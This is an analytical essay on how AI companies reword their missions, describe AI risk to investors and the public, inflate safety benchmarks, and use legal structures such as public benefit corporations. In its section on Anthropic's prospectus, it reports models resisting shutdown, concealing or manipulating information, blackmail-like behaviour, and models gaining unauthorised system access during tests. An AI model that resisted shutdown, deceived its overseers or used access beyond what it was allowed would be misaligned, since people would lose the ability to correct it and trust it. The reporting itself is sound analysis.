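Ebrahim goes too far when he concludes that the board has "apparently abandoned its mission of safety". He acknowledges that OpenAI still discusses safety and that the restructuring agreement includes several conditions meant to protect it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's *About* page still mentions safety just below the mission, and Taylor, in *Built to benefit everyone*, lists "building safe and aligned systems" among the restructured organisation's aims. People's safety depends more on whether the board uses its power to stop a release than on whether the mission statement includes the word "safely".

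OpenAI's public replies mostly predate the criticism. Before OpenAI filed its 2024 return, a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told AP that the organisation's mission had remained constant. Gioino presents as a response to the deletion OpenAI's statement that its "words and approach changed to serve the same goal", but OpenAI wrote this in December 2024 about the 2019 rewording. In the same passage, OpenAI accepts that the words changed together with its way of raising money.

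### Google's motto and its list of forbidden uses

In Google's 2004 prospectus, which featured the motto "Don't be evil", the founders argued that shareholders would be better off in the long run with a company that did good things "even if we forgo some short term gains". In spring 2018, despite headlines that it had dropped the motto, Google removed it from the opening of its code of conduct but kept it in the last line. The change did not reduce employees' duties, and the motto had never prevented any particular deal.

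After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew it. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles listing uses that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications that the contract required, so the principles may have cost it less than they seemed to.

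On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. In its place, the company promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and said it would proceed where it judged that likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks. Google had used a similar test in 2018, but had ruled out the applications on the list whatever their benefits. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the revision by pointing to a "global competition" for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

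On the same day, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors it expected to spend about $75 billion on capital investment that year, mostly for computing. The sums don't support a simple search for revenue as the link between the two events. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million, about 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion, though larger cloud contracts could follow.

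Competition explains the timing at least as well. OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. A rule against military work costs a company more once its rivals take that work. Some people may also have sincerely thought the rule was wrong, having since watched Russia invade Ukraine and believing that democratic governments needed better technology. Still, by deleting the rule, Google gave up a commitment that outsiders could check, which is a greater loss than any rewording in OpenAI's tax returns.

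### Anthropic's purpose and its plan

Anthropic has hardly changed its official purpose. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, the company committed to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". By 2024 it had changed that phrase to humanity's long-term benefit, and the 2026 prospectus uses the same wording. Willison, who looked for documents comparable to OpenAI's, found Anthropic's "much less interesting". The company didn't have to rewrite its purpose because it was so broad that it never conflicted with the business.

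Anthropic's account of how it would pursue that purpose has changed. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, the company said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had finished the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By 2026 Amodei was conceding that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and in the prospectus, the company described using AI to build better AI as central to its plans.

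The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. In the 2023 sentence, Anthropic was explaining a policy on publishing and did not promise to train weaker models than its rivals. In the same essay, it said it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In its first funding announcement, in May 2021, it had already described building more capable and general systems as part of its goal. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common tests. Some people who had dealt with the company believed its leaders had privately promised not to advance the frontier like this, but whether they did is still disputed.

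Anthropic was more ambitious with investors than in public from early on. In April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up". So part of what looks like a change over three years is a difference between audiences that already existed in 2023. A fairer measure of change compares Anthropic's 2026 prospectus with its 2023 pitch to investors, and its recent essays with *Core Views*. The investor message was about winning a race both times, while the public message changed from not wanting to accelerate progress to wanting every leading company to slow down together.

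Anthropic could have sincerely changed its mind. ChatGPT set off the race that Anthropic had hoped not to encourage, and once several companies were racing, holding back a model did much less to slow the technology. Anthropic's commercial interest and its need for money to train larger models also favoured release. It is similarly hard to separate principle from commercial motive in its 2026 decision to drop a commitment to pause from its safety policy, because rivals' actions affected both the argument for restraint and how much restraint would hurt its business.

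### What timing can prove

The date of a change to OpenAI's mission statement can rule out some explanations, but it is much weaker evidence that a commercial event caused the change. A restructuring in 2025 didn't produce a sentence that OpenAI published in 2018, and a word added in 2022 was not one of its founding promises. But OpenAI had a major commercial event in most years from 2019: its first billion dollars from Microsoft, its first product in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022, a much larger investment by Microsoft in January 2023, the conditional funding of 2024 and the restructuring of 2025. Its tax returns record the mission only once a year, so almost any change would have fallen close to something that brought in money.

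The direction of the changes doesn't show whether commercial pressure caused them either. If more money always led companies to say less about safety, OpenAI would not have added "safely" as its business was taking off. A critic can reply that a company with millions of customers needs to reassure them. But then commercial pressure could explain both adding the word and removing it, and other evidence would have to show which pressure was at work each time.

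Drafts, emails or board minutes that gave the reason for a change would be far stronger evidence. So would a deal that the company signed soon after deleting the wording that prohibited it. Of the deleted texts in the table below, only Google's list was specific enough for outsiders to look for such a deal.

| Company and date | Words removed or added | Commercial event at the time | Rival explanation |
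|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, April 2018 | "Safe" moved out of the main mission sentence | Founders had been discussing a for-profit company | The new mission could be fulfilled by helping others |
| OpenAI, return for 2018, signed November 2019 | Removed "openly share our plans and capabilities" | For-profit arm and Microsoft's first $1 billion, 2019 | Worry that publishing could be dangerous |
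| OpenAI, return for 2021 | "Help the world build" became "develop and responsibly deploy" | Growing sales of access to GPT-3 | A more accurate description of its work |
| OpenAI, return for 2022 | Added "safely" | Release of ChatGPT | Greater concern about more capable systems |
| OpenAI, return for 2024, signed November 2025 | Removed "safely", "safe AI technology" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Restructuring, October 2025 | Replacement of an outdated text with the Charter's mission |
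| Google, spring 2018 | "Don't be evil" moved to the end of the code of conduct | Dispute over a Pentagon contract | Routine editing |
| Google, June 2018 | Added a list of forbidden uses, including weapons | The same dispute | Protest by employees |
| Google, February 2025 | Removed the list | $75 billion investment plan; rivals' defence work | Changed views on national security |
| Anthropic, between 2021 and 2024 | "Cultural, social and technological improvement" became long-term benefit | Several rounds of investment | A simpler legal text |
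| Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | From not wishing to advance the rate of progress to using AI to build better AI | Growth of Claude and the sale of shares to the public | A race that Anthropic could no longer prevent by holding back |

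## How companies describe AI's dangers to investors, customers and the public

Companies also describe the same danger differently to different audiences. Anthropic is the best case for comparing these descriptions, because in the autumn of 2026 its chief executive and researchers were warning the public about AI while its lawyers were finishing a prospectus.

### One danger in several wordings

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he said (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). He put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, but was much less worried about current models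 than about the superintelligence they might help to build. Amodei has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

In its prospectus, Anthropic reports the same fear without saying whether its leaders share it. It writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose existential risks if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. The sentence gives no probability, and Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict that Anthropic's AI will end humanity. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

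Anthropic is much plainer about what has already gone wrong. It tells investors that its models have made "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information" and have shown "behavior resembling blackmail". It adds that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because models have become better at getting round safety techniques. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes a warning that a flaw in one version of Claude could pass into later versions and compound. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then read someone's personal information.

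| Audience | Where | How Anthropic or its staff describe the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Amodei's estimate | A 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Public | Hubinger, September 2026 | AI "could kill all humans"; over 10% within a decade |
| Investors | Risk factors | "Concerns" about existential risk if safeguards are lacking |
| Investors | Page 186, outside the risk factors | Misaligned AI could "cause large-scale harm through autonomous actions" |
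| Investors | Founders' letter | AI "can be used for ill as well as good" |
| Customers | Company page | Anthropic makes AI systems "you can rely on" |

The founders' sentence is about people misusing AI, while Hubinger fears a system that escapes human control. In the same letter, the founders write that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Ortutay (2026) observes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. Safety is therefore one of the reasons Anthropic gives people to buy its shares.

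Safety is also a reason to buy Claude. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts businesses by stressing how seriously it takes safety. A business mostly wants a system that doesn't leak data or make costly mistakes, but "safety" also refers to preventing human extinction, so a customer who pays for reliability may think they are supporting that work too. To some extent they are, since their money funds the whole company. But Anthropic can't tell from the purchase how much they would pay to make a catastrophe less likely.

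### How securities law shapes the wording

American law requires a prospectus to disclose the material risks of buying the shares, and investors can sue over omissions as well as false statements. In an ordinary annual report, a company can protect its forecasts from lawsuits by adding suitable warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection, although courts may still dismiss a claim if specific warnings accompanied the forecast. A company with ambitious plans therefore has good reason to list everything that could disrupt them.

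The law punishes companies much more for understating risks than for overstating them, because nobody loses money when a company warns of a disaster that never comes. Anthropic could therefore include the sentence about existential risk with little legal exposure, which makes the sentence weak evidence that the company considers extinction likely.

The length of the warnings is also weak evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its products are. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's had when it went public as Facebook in 2012. But Mills also gives a count of 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and presumably doesn't see them as a threat to human life. Legal caution and a complex business can also make risk factors long.

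Statements about the past are more informative, because companies can be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, which had discovered a privacy flaw and then referred back to general security warnings in its quarterly reports. Since then, lawyers have had a strong reason to write that something has happened and may happen again. That may be why Anthropic discusses blackmail and resistance to shutdown directly but is guarded about extinction.

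Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, the website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and legal liability, and they mostly did. Anthropic says its models may improve too quickly for its safety measures, and lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". It also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. For investors, this is a warning about uninsured losses, but it also means that many victims might never be compensated.

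Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company says little about risks to anyone but investors, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is more about the law than about Anthropic. A prospectus exists to protect people deciding whether to buy shares, and everyone else would bear the harm without making any such decision.

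Securities law also limits what a company may say before a share sale. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, it used a short notice under Rule 135, which lets a company state the basic facts of an offering without promoting it. Within days, according to Bloomberg Tax, it published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, and Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier followed in September. The law can explain the prospectus's guarded wording, but it didn't stop the company from speaking bluntly elsewhere.

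### False, selective, and true but useful

What companies say about danger differs between audiences mostly because they choose what to mention to each one. None of the statements quoted above is contradicted by the facts, as a denial by Anthropic that its models had ever resisted shutdown would be.

The existential-risk sentence is selective because it mentions concerns inside the company but omits the chief executive's estimate that the chance of disaster is as high as one in four. Anthropic also told investors it had found no evidence that the models in the break-ins pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. On its own, that statement could reassure readers too much. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged the same behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted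 evidence that the systems were real.

A true warning can also help to sell shares. In October, Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. According to Rijo, it added in its amended prospectus of 2 November that, by its internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition could bring extra safety rules into force, so investors needed to know. But Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, so it was also telling them that its plan was close to working, less than three weeks before its shares began trading.

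Readers can't tell from the wording which purpose mattered more. The law would have given Anthropic enough reason to add the sentence even if the news had been bad for sales.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms working on one in September and offered some satirical risk factors. The nearest real equivalent is a warning that OpenAI used to publish on its structure page, which didn't mention extinction. OpenAI told investors there that they could lose everything they put in, and advised them to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation" because it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI.

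Sam Altman's public statements about AI's dangers have changed over time. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* specified only one downside, disruption to jobs. OpenAI was raising far more money by then, which fits the theory that commercial success makes leaders play down danger. ChatGPT's success at following instructions may also have reassured him. By late 2026 he was again calling for more caution.

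Elon Musk has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, but SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus gave the subject less prominence than Anthropic's did. Risk factors took up 38 of its more than 250 pages, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. In one risk factor, SpaceX warns that its chatbot Grok has a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, which may be harsher than its standard products and carry greater risks. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If she is right, the law alone doesn't explain Anthropic's sentence, because SpaceX filed under the same rules and its founder has similar fears. The filings may differ partly because SpaceX still earns most of its revenue from satellites.

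### Whether the warnings are marketing

Warnings of catastrophe can work as "doom marketing" because they describe a very powerful product. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, then discusses how it could go wrong. An investor could ignore the dangers and read the description as a sales pitch. Warnings also attract press coverage, and may attract researchers who want to work on the world's most important problem.

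Anthropic's dealings with investors are the best evidence that danger can help sell AI. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for stronger controls on AI, accuses the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable self-improving systems while boasting to prospective investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". He calls the boasting private, although the plan was already public in the prospectus when he wrote. The contradiction he describes is still real. Danger also helped sell Claude Mythos, whose restricted release made limited access part of its appeal.

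Buyers paid about $81 billion for shares in the November offering, so the warnings didn't deter enough of them to stop the sale. It is much harder to tell whether the warnings attracted anyone, because Anthropic's rapid growth could have attracted the same buyers without any talk of extinction.

A common reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Scientists with no AI company to promote share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a 2023 statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other eminent researchers disagree, most prominently Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta for many years. So marketing departments didn't invent the danger, though they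 may still use it to promote their companies.

The behaviour of the largest technology companies is better evidence against the marketing theory. If talk of extinction sold AI, the companies with the most to sell should have used it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jensen Huang said he had never worried about the technology. A defender of the theory can answer that these companies already had customers and fame, and that warnings mainly help start-ups that need attention. That would also explain why Altman's warnings faded as OpenAI grew, but not why Amodei and his staff were still giving alarming estimates when Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars.

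In his January essay, as quoted by Axios, Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to impose any restraint on it. He expected the money to tempt the leaders of AI companies to play down the risks and hide warning signs. Anthropic's prospectus fits that prediction better than it fits the claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger as marketing, since the company used its mildest language about extinction where it was asking for the most money.

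### Whether they are a bid for favourable rules

David Sacks, an investor close to Donald Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written to suit itself. Frightened legislators pass safety laws, which cost large companies far less, relative to their size, than small ones. If a law cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

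Lansing adds in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) that safety advocacy is good publicity and that Anthropic prefers to shape the rules itself. Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047, a demanding AI safety bill, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model if there was an imminent risk that the model would kill more than 50 people.

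Lansing's account of SB 1047 is incomplete. Anthropic opposed the original text in July 2024, but after amendments it told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which also counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals. SB 53 could still favour Anthropic over its large competitors, because it requires them to publish the kind of safety policy Anthropic already had.

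In its prospectus, Anthropic says the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also says regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny than less transparent companies receive. A company would have to disclose such problems if they were real, whatever its motives. But if Anthropic's advocacy were achieving regulatory capture, it would have had fewer of them to disclose.

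The political risk factor is even harder to explain as a simple bid for favours. Anthropic writes that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, lists investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible results. Anthropic doesn't name Trump, but Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported a month earlier that his allies were casting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". The company was also in court over its blacklisting by the Pentagon.

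*Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) notes that companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, so the passage alone proves little. The government's hostility was real, though, and Anthropic told investors that it expected to continue its advocacy. Amodei has promised substantial financial backing for the company's policy proposals, including one on testing frontier models. A company that wanted only the current government's favor would have chosen a different message. Anthropic could still be hoping for better treatment from a later government, and regulatory capture doesn't require insincerity, since people who truly fear a catastrophe may also write rules that happen to suit their own company.

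### When a better safety score is only a better model

A company can also mislead people about safety by reporting test results. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from a model's general ability. If they don't, a company can raise its safety scores by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety research.

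The researchers first gave each model a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, that captured most of the differences between models. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means there is no consistent relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe. They repeated the comparison with the amount of computing used in training, for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it.

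| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
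| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. By that standard, TruthfulQA is hard to distinguish from a test of general ability. QuALITY and GPQA look even less like safety tests, but researchers use them to study scalable oversight, or supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check.

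When a company reports progress on safety, its choice of measure can matter more than the property it measures. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language test because it also rewards a model for getting more answers right, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A company that wanted to show progress on calibration could report the Brier score for each new model, which would tend to improve as the models became more accurate, even if their calibration did not.

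Companies could also choose which bias test results to present as evidence of safety. The BBQ benchmark contains questions that could invite a stereotyped answer. Some test for bias by providing too little information to answer, while others state the answer clearly and serve as a control. Scores on the control questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result.

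That example doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and a high correlation doesn't make a property worthless. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users even if the improvement came entirely from extra computing. But a company misleads people when it credits such an improvement to safety work, or implies that it has reduced the dangers that grow with capability. The results come from chat models available by 2024, many of them small, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's frontier models.

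Improvement on a benchmark is more impressive when scores tend to fall as models become more capable. Sycophancy got worse with capability, so a developer that reduced it in a larger model had probably done something specific to address it.

Some of the same researchers later built MASK, a benchmark published in 2025 that separates honesty from knowledge. It first establishes what a model believes by asking neutral questions, then pressures it to say something else. A model that states a mistaken belief doesn't count as lying. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest, so a company could report rising truthfulness scores while its models remained just as likely to lie.

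## Legal structures meant to protect the mission from profit

A company's directors must follow its charter until shareholders change it, whereas the company can describe danger differently to each audience. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their missions into their charters and given a separate body power over the company's board. Both also rely on Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) law, which lets directors put the mission ahead of profit but gives hardly anyone the power to make them do so.

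### What Delaware law requires

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company may help workers, customers or the public only where this also serves shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance those interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its charter.

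The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Cooley (2026), a law firm, explains that a decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board must choose between releasing a model now and testing it for three more months, losing $5.4 billion in sales. If the directors study both the safety evidence and the sales forecast, the law protects them whichever way they vote. Owning shares isn't by itself a conflict of interest, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock can vote.

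An ordinary company's directors could usually delay the model too, by arguing that a disaster would hurt shareholders later. Courts rarely second-guess that kind of business judgment. PBC status matters more when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A PBC's directors can weigh what the buyer would do with the company.

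A Delaware judge confirmed this in July 2026, in the first written decision on the point. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders. The deal let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 at its last fundraising, which could raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The judge dismissed the case, holding that a PBC's directors do not have to seek the best price above all else. Cooley points out that the shareholders complained only about money and never alleged that the directors ignored the company's mission.

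Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, they need shares worth $2 million or 2% of the company, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person would gain from the public benefit, so members of the public can't sue Anthropic under this law for failing to benefit humanity.

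Most shareholders with enough stock to sue would gain from higher profits, but they might still care about safety. Many of Anthropic's employees probably own more than $2 million in shares, and they could sue if the board neglected safety. They would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or wildly unreasonable. Even if they succeeded, Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for most such failures, so the employees might get only a court order.

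A PBC must also tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its public benefit, according to the Delaware Code's *§ 366. Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023). The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring them. Delaware doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though the company's charter can. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Gadinis (2026) says in *Berkeley Law professor* that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

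### How a company can drop the status

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Before then, a supermajority of shareholders had to approve the change, and those who objected could ask a court to value their shares and make the company buy them. Now a simple majority is enough once the board has proposed the change.

A company can drop benefit corporation status without announcing it, as Elon Musk's xAI did. Musk set it up in 2023 under Nevada's version of the benefit corporation law. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had ended the status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which is not a benefit corporation. There is no public evidence that xAI treated safety differently after the change, and Musk controlled the company before and after it.

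There is little research on whether becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes how a company behaves. Haskell Murray, a law professor, found in 2015 that fewer than a tenth of the early benefit corporations he checked had produced the reports their states required. In 2021 Michael Dorff and two colleagues found that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in PBCs. Neither study compared similar companies with and without the status, which would be difficult because founders who choose to run a PBC probably care more about the public to begin with. Case law on PBC directors' duties also remains scarce, although the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon.

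### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI first tried capping investors' returns. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in and promised anything above that to the nonprofit. It expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

Under OpenAI's cap on investor returns, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep it all. The cap therefore left ordinary commercial pressure in place until OpenAI had become extraordinarily profitable, after which investors would have had no financial reason to push for more.

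OpenAI later loosened the cap. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. OpenAI abolished the cap in its October 2025 restructuring and gave investors conventional shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has since sold new shares, which has presumably reduced the Foundation's percentage.

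Whether the Foundation gained from the exchange depends on how much money OpenAI makes. OpenAI never published the total of its caps, so the table below assumes a total of $1 trillion and leaves out the possible extra shares.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
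| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with 26% as long as the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. It does much worse if the total goes far above that, because the restructuring took away most of its claim on the enormous profits that the cap was meant for.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

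Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete legal control of the company, and no shareholder could vote it out. On 17 November 2023, the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

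OpenAI's board could legally dismiss the chief executive but could not stop the staff from leaving. Microsoft had offered them jobs and already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so the work could have continued there with less oversight. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and fear that the company would collapse could also explain the revolt, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

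The dispute may not have been about safety. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that safety concerns reportedly played a part. But the law firm that investigated for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust, and said concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead to the decision. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that profit defeated safety, though it strongly suggests that employees and investors can defeat a board that has full legal control.

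### What two attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the agreement of two state attorneys general for its restructuring, because the nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states supervise charities. Each announced in October 2025 that it would not object, after OpenAI had accepted conditions. The main ones were:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
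- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can stop a release even if the model would otherwise qualify.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, where he may only observe. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who were not on the company's board.
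- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI also told California that it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and would remain in the state.

The condition on safety questions is stricter than ordinary PBC law because it bars directors from weighing shareholders' returns. But it applies only if the company's directors treat a question as one of safety. A release date affects both revenue and testing time, so a board could call a disputed release a commercial matter. The committee's power to stop a release is the better protection because it doesn't depend on how the board classifies the question.

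Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School doubts that the new arrangement constrains the people overseeing OpenAI more than the old one did. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. If the Foundation overruled the company, those directors would therefore be overruling themselves. Fried expects no trouble from them soon, but argues that the structure has to work for decades, under directors who are not yet known. He also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement if its terms made it difficult to sell shares to the public.

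Fried thinks OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission matters little as long as the Foundation keeps its veto. That view relies heavily on the attorneys general, who are elected politicians with limited staff, to enforce the agreement, since the public can't.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He had given the organisation $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. By the trial in spring 2026, he had two main claims. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that OpenAI had taken money for a charitable purpose and then abandoned it. The second, unjust enrichment, was that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had profited as a result. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them.

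After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed both claims. The time limit was three years, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

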